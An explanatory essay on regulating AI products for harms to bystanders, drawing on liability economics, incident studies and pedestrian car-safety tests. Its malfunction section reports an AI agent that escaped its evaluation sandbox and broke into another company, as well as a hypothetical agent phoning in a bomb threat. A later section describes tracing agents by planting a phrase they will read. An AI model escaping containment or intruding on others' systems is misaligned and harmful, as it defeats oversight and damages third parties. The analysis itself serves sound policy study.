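# Regulating AI products for harms to bystanders rather than to their users

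## Who counts as a bystander to an AI product?

Most product safety rules protect the person who buys or uses the product. A smaller group protects people who do neither, such as the pedestrian in front of a car or the family living beside a sprayed field. AI products can injure people in both positions, and two lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, show the difference. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old user, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his suicide. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her, sued over the son's conversations with the chatbot. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*, quote the complaint, which calls Adams an "innocent third party who never used ChatGPT". Although these are allegations, Raine could at least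 have seen an on-screen warning, which Adams could not.

### Five roles

Five terms describe who stands where when an AI product does harm:

- A *developer* is the company that builds an AI model or product.
- A *deployer* is a business or public body that puts an AI product to work in its own activity, such as an airline with a booking chatbot.
- A *user* is the person who chooses to operate an AI product or gives it instructions.
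- A *decision subject* is a person about whom a deployer's AI system makes or informs a decision.
- A *bystander* is a person whom an AI product harms although that person neither uses it nor has agreed to deal with those who supply or run it.

Many newer cases involve an *AI agent*, a system that takes actions with little step-by-step instruction, such as sending messages, buying things or changing files.

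Researchers have not settled on a term for bystanders. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) separates "interacting" from "non-interacting" stakeholders, and the second group ranges from the unknowing subject of a fake image to society as a whole. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI subject" for anyone an AI system affects. That is too broad here because it includes users, such as the paper's example of a student whom Google's Gemini chatbot told to die. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, comes closer with "affected stakeholder", which means an entity that AI decisions or outputs affect indirectly.

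The European Union's AI Act mentions "affected persons" in its definition of AI literacy but does not define the term. The Act's 68 definitions, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, cover the provider (roughly, the developer) and the deployer, but people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not count as deployers. A draft of the Act, available at Digital Policy Alert, did define "affected person", but the final article omits that definition.

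### Hard cases

A woman filmed on the pavement by a passing car's cameras did not buy the car or sign anything. People disagree about when recording alone amounts to harm, but if it does, she is a bystander. Writers on self-driving cars make a similar distinction between people inside the vehicle and people outside it. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethical Tension Between Occupant and Non-Occupant Safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2019) distinguishes passengers from pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, and points out that the passengers are the manufacturer's likely customers.

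A job applicant scored by an employer's software is a borderline case. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) uses the term "decision-subject" for a loan applicant in the same position. The applicant chose to deal with the employer, knows who it is, and can ask it for reasons. But the applicant did not choose the software and usually can't refuse it without giving up the job. A rule that binds the employer can protect the applicant through their existing relationship, whereas the filmed woman has no such relationship with anyone. The people whose old applications trained the software are closer to her position, because agreeing to be considered for a loan or a job does not amount to agreeing to help build a scoring system.

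A website owner is clearly a bystander when someone else's agent floods the site's server with requests. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service. The victim can see the traffic but cannot tell whose agent sent it. The owner of a public website agrees to ordinary visits, but that agreement stops well short of traffic heavy enough to crash the server. The example also shows that a bystander can be a company.

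Even close relatives of a user are bystanders, because living with someone doesn't mean agreeing to anything with the company behind their chatbot. Their status is less clear when they have given the user some authority to act for them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. If that passenger had asked the user to book for both of them, she agreed to deal with someone who runs the agent, but hardly to lose her seat.

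A person who pays for an AI assistant and then loses money to a scam run by somebody else's agent is a bystander with respect to that agent. Whether someone is a bystander depends on the event, just as a driver can be a pedestrian an hour later. Any other reading would narrow the category towards people who use no AI at all.

Whether a merchant counts as a bystander depends partly on what it knows about the buyer. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that computer science has neglected third parties who do business with agents, and that these parties need to know whom an agent is acting for before they can decide whether to trade. A shop that knowingly sells to a customer's agent has agreed to deal with the customer, so it isn't a bystander if the bargain turns out badly. It has a better claim to be one if it doesn't know who or what is buying.

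### Four routes to a bystander

Li and colleagues coded 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) and found that most harmed people who were not interacting with the system. They contrast this with an earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents across all kinds of AI, where the vast majority harmed the person interacting with it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology. Some of it may come from reporting, since newspapers are keen to cover deepfakes, and some from definitions, since a job applicant could plausibly be counted in either group. The counts do not settle how large the problem is, but they are useful for showing how AI harms bystanders, which happens in at least four ways.

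In a **malfunction**, the product does something its user did not want and harms someone else. Riedl and Desai call this the "errant tool" problem and borrow a hypothetical from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, in which a student asks an agent for a way out of a boring lecture and the agent phones in a bomb threat. Chocron and colleagues recount a real case from 2026, when an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. The developer is usually best placed to prevent malfunctions because it can test the product in far more situations than any one user will meet. Deployers and users share the job where they choose the agent's tools, permissions and stopping conditions.

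Some failures that look like malfunctions result from design choices. Elaine Herzberg was walking her bike across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car killed her. According to the crash investigators' preliminary report, quoted by Borenstein and colleagues, the car's software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that it needed to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce erratic driving. It relied on the person at the wheel to step in, but had not designed the system to alert that person.

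In cases of misuse, the product does what the user wants and the user means harm. Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of their 499 incidents, more than any other cause, and much of it consisted of deepfakes for fraud, defamation or sexual humiliation. Users who mean harm won't prevent it, so prevention falls to whoever controls access. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts, but it can do neither once it publishes the model for anyone to download. Li and colleagues report that the "nudification" tools they could identify ran on openly available models such as Stable Diffusion. In those cases the business that packages the model into an app is the better target for regulation. Errors in development, chiefly made-up facts, caused most of the harm to people interacting with the systems, while deliberate or undisclosed use caused most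 of the harm to everyone else, so a developer could make its model much more accurate and still do little for bystanders.

**Influence.** The product changes the user, who then harms someone. The Adams complaint alleges this. Collins and colleagues note that the publicly available chats contain no specific conversation about killing Adams, so a filter looking for requests to plan violence would have found nothing in them. The user is a poor safeguard in these cases because their own judgment is impaired. Relatives may notice the change but can't see the conversations. The developer can, at least in principle, watch for a pattern over weeks of chat and alter how the product responds. Influence and misuse can also occur together. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a suit by a woman who says the chatbot both encouraged her ex-boyfriend's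 delusions and helped him produce false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients.

Many uses of an AI product, each close to harmless, can add up to damage. Several magazines closed their online submission pages after a flood of poor AI-written stories overwhelmed their editors, an example Li and colleagues file under "overburdening ecosystems". One bad story takes an editor a few minutes. No single user did the damage, so telling each of them to take more care would change little. The party best placed to act is one that can see and limit the total, such as a platform, a developer with a large share of the traffic, or a public authority. Incident databases mostly miss such harm because they record single events. Company filings mostly miss a related kind, harm to things like the information ecosystem or democratic processes. Allmendinger and colleagues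 compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to American investors. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of these wider harms. Because such harms fall on everyone, no single victim is well placed to hold the company to account.

### Why warnings and consent do not reach a stranger

Bystanders suffer an *external harm*, which is a harm that falls on someone outside a transaction and is therefore not reflected in the price. A user might pay $20 for an agent that checks competitors' prices all night. That covers the developer's computers and profit, but if the agent floods a server with requests, the server's owner has to pay for the consequences without having agreed to any of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about an agent that orders industrial supplies, where a bad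 order can endanger workers who had no part in the decision to let the agent buy.

Warnings, consent and terms of service all work through the transaction, so they protect users tolerably well and strangers badly. A warning helps only people who read it and can act on it. In pesticide regulation, the British Health and Safety Executive's guidance *Bystander & resident exposure* assumes that bystanders "take no action to avoid or control exposure", so the protection has to come from the product and the way people apply it. Parts of the car industry have instead expected bystanders to help protect themselves. Borenstein and colleagues cite the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who asked pedestrians near self-driving cars to be lawful and considerate, and proposals that cyclists carry electronic beacons. They object that this moves the duty of care onto the people at risk. Beacons also fail to protect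 cyclists who forget them or are visiting from a city that doesn't use them.

A warning to the user can still protect bystanders indirectly, as when a manual tells a business to cap how often its agent contacts a website. This depends on the user being careful and well-meaning, so a warning may help with malfunctions but won't stop someone who uses the product to stalk another person.

Users can consent only for themselves. As Shi and DiFranzo put it, access to a customer's account does not imply authority over every traveller on the booking. Lawmakers can sometimes require consent from the person affected instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without those people's consent. This works because the system's maker can know in advance that there will be a person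 in the picture. It doesn't work when an agent floods a website with traffic, because nobody can know beforehand which website's operator to ask.

Terms of service are a contract between the company and its user. They may forbid the user to harm others, and the company may close the account of someone who does, but a stranger who is harmed normally has no say in whether it does so. The stranger may not even know which company to write to. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Records of what an agent had done were clearly visible in 37 of them, and a way for anyone to challenge an action was clearly visible in one. Their count covers only public material, so companies may have better complaints procedures that they don't describe, though undisclosed procedures are not much use to a stranger.

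### Three instruments

If a bystander cannot bargain or take precautions, someone else has to make the product safer or pay for the damage. Governments have three main ways to make that happen.

A *safety standard* is a stated requirement for a product, best expressed as a test with a pass mark. It applies before harm occurs. For an agent, the test might set a maximum number of requests to any one website across a thousand trial tasks. Developers already write rules like this for themselves. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reprints guidance in which Anthropic compares its model Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. The comparison is good, except that contractors don't write the building code, whereas developers write their own rules. With a public standard, the company that has to meet the pass mark no longer chooses it.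 But a standard covers only what someone has worked out how to test, and it is easier to test for a flood of requests than for a slow change in a user's beliefs.

A standard does not by itself determine who checks that products comply, or when. Under *type approval*, an authority must approve the product's design before the maker sells any unit. Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that its product meets the standard, and the authority checks afterwards. Type approval can keep a dangerous product away from bystanders, but it also delays safe ones. Self-certification is quicker, but a false declaration may go unnoticed until someone is injured. Both approaches are harder to apply to software, because it changes after the check. The AI Act calls a change a "substantial modification" if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects whether the system still complies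 or alters the system's intended purpose.

*Liability* is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened. The prospect of paying can make a company careful beforehand, and the company can choose its own precautions without waiting for a regulator to specify them. Under *strict liability*, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. But liability is a weak deterrent when the defendant is *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay the damages a court would award, and it doesn't deter at all without *attribution*, the tracing of a harm to the product and the person or company that caused it. In the Hugging Face break-in, the victim saw the attack and OpenAI separately saw odd behaviour in its own evaluation, but the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to make such tracing routine. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase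 where the agent will read it, then asks the company hosting the model to search its logs for that phrase within a short time window. The method doesn't cover agents that run entirely on their owners' machines, because no outside company has logs to search.

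## Why do buyers and sellers neglect harm to others?

People who know that a ladder tends to collapse will pay less for it or buy another one, so its maker has a reason to build a stronger ladder even if no court would make it pay for a fall. Shavell (2008) states more generally in *Liability for Accidents* that if customers know a product's risks perfectly, they pay less for risky products, which gives makers the right incentive to reduce the danger without liability law. Real customers know far less, particularly about new and complicated products, so the market protects them imperfectly, though it still gives makers some reason to reduce the danger.

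Now suppose the ladder stays up but drops bolts on people walking underneath. Better information no longer helps much, because a buyer who knows the exact odds of hitting a passer-by still has no financial reason to pay for a better ladder, unless the buyer expects to pay for the injury. Whether the market protects strangers therefore depends on whether users have to pay for the harm they cause and can afford to.

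### What users can pay and what makers build

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, analysed what happens when users can't pay for the harm they cause. Their examples range from a lawnmower that flings a stone into a neighbour's eye to a gun used in a murder. They note that American courts have sometimes let bystanders recover money from the manufacturer when a product malfunctions, such as a car whose brakes fail. Courts have traditionally refused when the product worked as designed or the user meant to do harm.

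In the model, the chance that one unit of a product injures a stranger is π(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the amount the maker spends on safety and *y* is the cost of the care the user takes. Increasing either lowers the chance, though each further dollar helps less than the last. An injury costs the stranger *d*. The user has assets *w*, which may be less than *d*, while the maker can always pay. Makers compete on price and safety, and buyers can see both before they choose, but makers can't see how careful a buyer will be afterwards.

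The best outcome for everyone combined, including the stranger, is the one with the lowest total of

*x* + *y* + π(*x*, *y*)*d*

People should buy a unit only if it is worth at least as much to them as the cost of its safety features, the cost of care and the expected harm combined.

If users had to pay for every injury and had enough money to do so, they would bear the product's full cost in a competitive market, since they would pay for the injuries directly and for the maker's costs through the price. They would be careful, pay extra for any safety feature that prevents more harm than it costs, and not buy the product when its full cost exceeds its value. Even if they didn't care about strangers, they would demand the right design, so the maker would need no threat of a lawsuit to supply it.

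If *w* is smaller than *d*, the user can lose only *w*, and the last term in the user's sum falls to π(*x*, *y*)*w*. This is the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats an accident with a $100,000 bill the same as one with a $30,000 bill. Such people take too little care and do too many risky things. They also have less reason to insure themselves, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses they would not otherwise bear. Companies can be judgment-proof too. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

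In Hay and Spier's model, users who can't pay damages in full also buy products with too few safety features, because makers design for their customers and these customers have few assets to lose. The proposed remedy is *residual-manufacturer liability*, under which the user pays damages up to the limit of their assets, *w*, and the maker pays the shortfall, *d* − *w*. The maker has to raise its price to cover its expected payments, so the user again bears the full expected harm, partly through the price and partly through damages. That gives the maker a reason to choose the right safety features and stops people from buying too much of the product.

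The user will still be too careless, because they still have only *w* to lose. Hay and Spier show that no other way of dividing strict liability between user and maker does better when all users are alike. They hold the user liable first because the maker can't supervise how people use the product, and exempting users would remove their financial reason to be careful.

### A safety feature nobody buys

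Suppose a product can do $1,000,000 of damage to a bystander, and its user has $100,000. The chance of an injury is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a safety feature that costs $200 a year would cut that chance to 1 in 2,000.

| Yearly amounts | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the feature | $0 | $200 |
| Expected harm to bystanders | $1,000 | $500 |
| User's expected damages | $100 | $50 |
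| Shortfall that the user can't pay | $900 | $450 |
| User's total if nobody pays the shortfall | $100 | $250 |
| User's total if the maker pays it and raises the price to match | $1,000 | $700 |

A feature that costs $200 and prevents $500 of expected harm is well worth having. But if only $50 of that harm would fall on the user, the user won't spend $200 to prevent it. A maker that included the feature anyway would lose customers to a rival whose product cost $200 less.

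If the maker has to pay the shortfall, the maker and user together save the full $500. The version with the feature then costs the user $300 a year less overall, so the maker builds it and the user buys it, even if neither thinks about bystanders.

If only users are liable, a user would need more than $400,000 in assets before the feature was worth buying. Even wealthy users have little reason to buy it if victims can't find them. A user with $1,000,000 and a 1 in 10 chance of having to pay faces the same expected bill, $100, as the user in the table. Hay and Spier note that their results also hold for wealthy users who will probably escape responsibility. This matters for AI agents because a victim often can't tell whose agent did the damage.

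One standard answer to untraceable harm is to raise damages. If injurers pay only one time in ten, Shavell explains, courts can restore the incentive by awarding ten times the harm. In this example, damages would be $10 million, which the millionaire couldn't pay either.

### When charging the maker backfires

Residual-manufacturer liability works less well when users differ. Hay and Spier describe a product that costs $10 to make. Of its potential buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99, while the other 1% each cause $300 of harm and value it at $310.01. Nobody can reduce the risk, the harmful buyers have no assets to pay damages with, and the maker can't tell the two groups apart.

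With no liability for the maker, the price is $10, everyone buys, and society gains $296.02 for every hundred people. If the maker must pay for the harm, its average cost rises to $13, which is a cent more than the safe buyers will pay. The safe buyers stop buying, only the harmful buyers remain, and the price rises to $310. The gain to society falls to one cent for every hundred people.

The example is extreme, but the worry is reasonable for AI products. A fraudster who takes thousands of dollars from each victim won't mind a higher subscription price, while a student might cancel. Hay and Spier show that when harmful users are instead the more price-sensitive group, requiring the maker to pay any damages the user can't pay works better than holding only the user liable.

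The example makes liability look worse than it often would be, for two reasons. First, the maker can't make the product safer, so liability reduces sales without improving the design. Second, the maker can't control what customers do after the sale. That assumption is realistic for guns but less so for an AI model that runs on the developer's own servers. Hay and Spier contrast manufacturers with employers, who can supervise their workers and dismiss them. A developer that hosts its own model has more control over its customers than a manufacturer does, but less than an employer has over its workers.

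Unequal wealth among users causes a different distortion. If makers could see who was rich, they would sell everyone the same well-designed product and charge poorer users extra for the damages the maker might have to pay on their behalf. Because makers can't see this, poorer users would pretend to be rich to get the lower price. Makers respond by selling a version with so many safety features that only someone with a lot to lose would choose it, so wealthy users pay for more safety than the risk justifies. Under Hay and Spier's assumptions, the rule is still worth having if a large enough share of users can't pay damages, but holding only users liable is better if nearly all of them can.

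A tax on the product or compulsory insurance for users would also raise the price and discourage overuse, but neither is enough to get safer designs. A flat $900 tax on the product in the table would be the same with or without the safety feature, so the user would still refuse to pay $200 for the feature.

Harm may also involve products from several companies. Timothy McVeigh blew up the federal building in Oklahoma City with fertiliser and diesel fuel in a rented truck. Hay and Spier ask whether the fertiliser company, the fuel company and the rental company should all be responsible for the 168 deaths, and leave the question open. The same question will arise for AI agents that combine one company's model with another's app and a third's payment system.

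### Evidence from cars

Hay and Spier's argument is theoretical, but cars give a rough idea of how much harm buyers can ignore, since researchers can compare deaths inside a vehicle with deaths outside it. *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (White, 2004) estimates that for each fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people occur. It also estimates that for every million light trucks (including SUVs) that replace cars, between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die each year.

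An earlier working paper with the same main title, White (2002), describes the method. White used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999, including about 136,000 two-vehicle crashes involving cars and 14,000 crashes in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist. She estimated how the chance of a death varied with vehicle type, after adjusting for factors such as speeding, darkness, seat belts and the ages of those involved. She then calculated what would happen if cars replaced the larger vehicles.

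This approach takes the number of crashes as given, but White thought the true harm to outsiders might be larger, because drivers who sit higher tend to underestimate their speed. Her data also included each vehicle's type but not its weight, so the results combine the effects of weight, shape and front height.

Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) found in *Pounds That Kill* that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40–50%, for a given weight of the vehicle that is hit. Three different methods of isolating the effect of weight supported this finding. The data covered 4.8 million two-vehicle collisions in eight American states, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Heavy cars and SUVs*. Few of these collisions killed anyone. NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities* gives the overall chance as 0.19%, so a buyer could drive a heavy car for a lifetime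 and never see the difference. Anderson and Auffhammer put the national external cost of accidents at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a petrol tax of $0.97 a gallon.

Drivers of small cars can protect themselves by buying bigger ones, which is why White calls the process an arms race. If everybody did so, crashes between vehicles could even become less deadly than when all the cars were small, but pedestrians can't protect themselves this way.

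Hay and Spier's wealthy user behaves well because that user pays for every injury, but most drivers pay only if they were careless. White found that courts apply the same standard of care to a heavy truck as to a small car, so a careful driver of a heavy vehicle owes nothing for the extra damage its weight does. When White wrote, the most common minimum for compulsory insurance was $25,000 per injured person, so insurers had little reason to charge more for vehicles that caused losses far above that amount. In Missouri, one insurer charged pickup and SUV owners less for liability cover than it charged car owners.

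More recently, SSTI's *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans’ lives in danger* (2024) reported an analysis by *The Economist* in which the heaviest 1% of SUVs and trucks were responsible for more than a dozen deaths in other vehicles for each life they saved. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysis, covered in Streetsblog's *Study* (2025), found that extra weight above roughly 4,000 pounds no longer makes occupants significantly safer, and the average American car already weighs about 4,100 pounds.

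Some car buyers may be paying for protection they don't get. Telling them so might help a little, but it wouldn't give them a reason to pay more for a car that is safer for pedestrians. The crash studies don't show whether buyers know about the danger to others and discount it or have never thought about it, but in either case the price of the car doesn't include that danger.

### Reputation, contracts and conscience

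Makers have reasons besides the law to limit harm to bystanders. They may fear for their reputations, business customers may insist on safety terms in contracts, and most users don't want to hurt anyone.

Reputation protects customers much better than it protects strangers, at least in finance. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied what happened to share prices when British authorities punished listed companies between 2001 and January 2011. Regulators at the time usually kept an investigation secret until they had settled the penalty, so investors learned of the wrongdoing and the fine on the same day. Any fall in the company's value beyond the fine gives an estimate of the damage to its reputation.

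On average, this damage was nearly nine times the fine, but it appeared only when the company had wronged its customers or investors. When the victims were outsiders, such as people harmed by money laundering, share prices didn't react. Armour and colleagues had expected this difference, because customers who learn that a bank has cheated other customers have reason to fear being next, whereas they learn little from harm to strangers about how the bank will treat them. In a summary for VoxEU, they conclude that penalties should be much greater when outsiders are the victims.

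The sample was small, because exclusions, such as cases where the news had leaked early, reduced it from 83 cases to about 40. Earlier American studies found the same pattern, however. It is harder to know how far the result extends beyond finance. The victims of money laundering are scattered and mostly anonymous, while a person whose death is linked to a chatbot can be identified by name and photograph. Customers, employees and politicians may well react to such a death, but they are less likely to react to ten thousand overloaded websites.

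Contracts can protect some bystanders indirectly. An airline that must pay for whatever its AI system does to strangers will demand safeguards from the developer, and may ask the developer to cover part of any damages. The airline is an example of Hay and Spier's solvent user, and its bargaining is a good reason not to regulate every detail of what large companies buy. But when a buyer doesn't expect to pay for harm to strangers, neither side has a financial reason to protect them in the contract, and the strangers take no part in negotiating it.

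The safety feature in the table costs $200 and saves the user $50, so users would buy it only if they cared enough about others to pay the remaining $150. It spares bystanders $450 of expected loss that the user would never have paid for, so the user would have to value a stranger's dollar at about a third of their own. Many people would probably do so for a danger they could see, but fewer will for a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm hidden in a software product's settings. People who set out to defraud or stalk someone won't do so at all.

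Unlike bystanders, users of an AI product can at least switch to another or demand better terms, even if they suffer more harm in total. Some commentators on AI policy think third-party harm already gets too much attention. They suspect that people who stress it mostly have rare catastrophes in mind, and that businesses adopting AI need answers about more ordinary disputes, which contracts can often settle. They have a point that ordinary disputes are neglected. It is less clear that harm to bystanders is rare, because the incident counts by Li and colleagues and by Velázquez and colleagues point in opposite directions.

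### Lawsuits or rules in advance?

The same commentators doubt that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies much more careful. If they are right, that weakens the case for liability but not necessarily for safety standards. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four conditions for choosing between the two.

If a company understands its product's dangers better than regulators do, it makes sense to let the company choose its precautions and pay when they fail. Developers usually know more than regulators about what a change to a model would cost, but they may know less about harm to strangers, who seldom complain to them. A regulator that collects reports from many companies could notice problems that each company misses.

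A rule that requires precautions before any accident works equally well on rich and poor companies. Even a company with no assets, which couldn't pay for a hospital's ruined records, can limit how many requests its agent sends.

Liability also fails when those responsible are likely to escape a lawsuit, either because victims can't trace the harm or because suing isn't worth their while. Shavell describes a case in which spending one hundredth of the harm on care would prevent it entirely, yet the harm is smaller than the cost of suing. Because no one sues, the injurer doesn't spend the money. An AI agent that wastes an hour of a thousand strangers' time would fit this description well.

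The remaining condition is the cost of running each system. Liability has an advantage because legal costs arise only after someone has suffered harm, whereas regulators have to check safe products along with dangerous ones. But estimates cited by Shavell suggest that the cost of lawyers, courts and the time of those involved comes to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

On these grounds, Shavell would leave typical accidents mainly to liability and directly limit serious hazards to health or the environment. Liability suits a delivery robot that runs over someone's foot, if its owner can be identified and can pay. Harm from thousands of cheap AI agents run by people with few assets looks more like pollution, which direct limits suit better.

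Most products fall somewhere between these cases, and governments can combine regulation and liability. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability is too weak because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. Using both is generally better than relying on either. A standard can set a minimum that applies even to companies that couldn't pay damages, while liability gives companies that could pay a reason to do more than the minimum.

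The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer point out that new products can bring society benefits that their makers don't capture, and that fear of lawsuits may keep some of those products off the market. They argue that meeting a safety standard should sometimes protect a company from liability entirely and sometimes only reduce what it owes. Full protection is risky for bystanders when the standard is new and incomplete. If the standard misses a danger, the victims bear the loss and the company has no financial reason to look for the danger.

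## How do car rules protect pedestrians?

Pedestrians have no say in which cars other people buy, so regulators in many countries test cars on their behalf. A machine fires a dummy head or leg at the front of a parked car, and sensors inside the dummy part record how violently it stops. This is a *proxy test*, a laboratory measurement that stands in for the real harm. A car that fails can't go on sale in Europe but can in the United States, where shoppers have been able to look up results for some models since September 2026.

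### From a crash to a pass mark

Investigators who studied pedestrian crashes from the 1970s onwards found that most victims are crossing the road, so the car hits them from the side. Typically, the bumper strikes the leg, the front edge of the bonnet hits the thigh or hip, and the body pivots until the head hits the bonnet or windscreen. Head injuries cause most of the deaths, while leg injuries often leave survivors with a lasting disability. The American car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2024), estimates that 53 of every 1,000 crashes between a vehicle and a pedestrian kill the pedestrian, while only 2.6 of every 1,000 crashes between vehicles kill anyone.

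The bonnet is thin sheet metal and bends easily. The danger comes from the engine, hinges and suspension mounts a few centimetres below, which stop a pedestrian's head almost at once when it pushes the bonnet down onto them. Designers can leave more empty space under the bonnet, use mounts that collapse, or fit a device that lifts the bonnet at the moment of impact.

Regulators test cars with separate dummy body parts because a machine can aim each one at a chosen spot and get nearly the same result each time. A whole dummy would look more realistic, but its head lands in a different place from run to run. Testing the parts separately doesn't show how the whole body moves, which matters a lot with tall vehicles.

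The laboratory converts the head part's readings into a single number, the Head Injury Criterion (HIC):

HIC = the maximum, over all times *t*₁ and *t*₂, of (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (mean deceleration between *t*₁ and *t*₂)^2.5

Time is in seconds and deceleration is in *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. In the pedestrian tests, a computer calculates the score for every time window of up to 15 milliseconds within the impact and keeps the highest. A head that slows at a steady 100 g for 10 milliseconds scores 0.01 × 100^2.5, which is 1,000. At 80 g for the same time it scores about 572, so cutting the deceleration by a fifth lowers the score by more than two-fifths.

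The exponent comes from experiments at Wayne State University in Detroit, where researchers dropped the heads of cadavers onto hard surfaces and noted when the skull fractured. A head can withstand a very high deceleration if it is brief enough, and 2.5 roughly fits that trade-off. On the injury curves that car engineers commonly use, a score of 1,000 corresponds to about a one-in-six chance of a severe head injury. The formula also ignores rotation of the head, which can damage the brain even when the skull stays intact.

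Simple physics shows why a few centimetres of space under the bonnet matter. A head moving at 35 km/h that slows at a steady 100 g stops in about 10 milliseconds, over a distance of 4.8 cm. If it has only 3 cm, it must slow at about 160 g, and the score doubles to roughly 2,000. Speed matters even more, because with the same 4.8 cm to stop in, the score rises with the fourth power of speed, to about 1,700 at 40 km/h and 4,200 at 50 km/h. Heads slow less steadily in real impacts, but a bonnet that passes comfortably at the test speed may still be deadly at speeds not far above it.

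### The UN tests

The same basic tests appear in two United Nations documents with different legal force. Global Technical Regulation No. 9, agreed in 2008, is a template. Countries that voted for it, including the United States, undertook to start the process of putting it into their own law. UN Regulation No. 127 is the version that European authorities and many others apply when they decide whether to approve a car. (The American standard for automatic braking is also called No. 127, which is a coincidence.)

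The tests use a 3.5 kg model head for a child and a 4.5 kg one for an adult, and both hit the car at 35 km/h. Technicians mark out the test zones with a tape that runs from the ground up over the bumper and along the bonnet. The child's zone is between 1,000 and 1,700 mm along the tape and the adult's is between 1,700 and 2,100 mm, as far as the bonnet extends. HIC must not exceed 1,000 over at least half of the child's zone and two-thirds of both zones together. Elsewhere it may reach 1,700, which gives makers some room for hinges and other parts that are hard to soften.

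To test for leg injuries, a machine fires a flexible dummy leg at the bumper at 40 km/h. Sensors measure how far the shin bends and how far the knee ligaments stretch. For vehicles with high bumpers, testers use a dummy thigh instead, because those bumpers would hit a person above the knee.

The American rating programme uses similar parts, but it takes its speeds and limits mostly from Euro NCAP, a European programme that scores cars for consumers. To earn a full score under NHTSA's decision, a car must meet tougher targets than those in the UN rules, but it can fall well short of the full-score targets and still pass overall.

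| | UN Regulation No. 127 | American rating programme |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of head | 35 km/h | 40 km/h |
| HIC | At most 1,000 over two-thirds of the zone and 1,700 elsewhere | Full points at 650, none at 1,700 |
| Speed of lower leg | 40 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Bending of shin | At most 340 newton-metres, with a small area allowed 380 | Full points at 282, none at 340 |
| Stretch of inner knee ligament | At most 22 mm | Full points at 19 mm, none at 22 mm |
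| Result of failing | No approval | No pass on the government's ratings website |

### Europe's approval rules

European countries use type approval, which has included pedestrian tests for new designs since 2005, though the early tests were milder than today's. Every carmaker has to pass them, so none can undercut its rivals by leaving out the safer bonnet.

The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 extended the zone tested for head impacts to parts of the windscreen. It also requires automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists. Such braking became a condition of approval for new designs in July 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026. In the UN braking test, a dummy crosses in front of the car in good light. The car must stop in time at speeds up to about 40 km/h and slow down by a set amount at higher speeds, up to 60 km/h.

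The same law also brought in lane-keeping, detection of drowsy or distracted drivers, and technology that prompts drivers to stop speeding, according to Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023). These devices act before a crash, so they can help even when no bonnet design could make the collision survivable.

### Three unfinished American efforts

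In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA buys some to test. No federal standard in force limits how badly the front of a car may injure a pedestrian. The agency has been working on binding standards for bonnets and brakes, and on a voluntary rating.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024) proposes a bonnet standard based on a UN rule published 16 years earlier. It would apply head tests to passenger vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, with additions to the UN version meant to ensure that pickups and large SUVs provide the same protection. NHTSA expects the standard to save 67 lives a year, which is under 1% of the 7,522 pedestrians killed in 2022. The Department of Transportation values a prevented death at a little over $13 million, so saving 67 lives a year would still justify spending roughly $55 on every new vehicle sold,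 before counting injuries.

Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, urged the agency to adopt the proposed rule, but the agency has not issued a final version. Carmakers would have to comply from the first 1 September that falls at least two years after the final rule is published, so a rule published early in 2027 would not bind them until September 2029.

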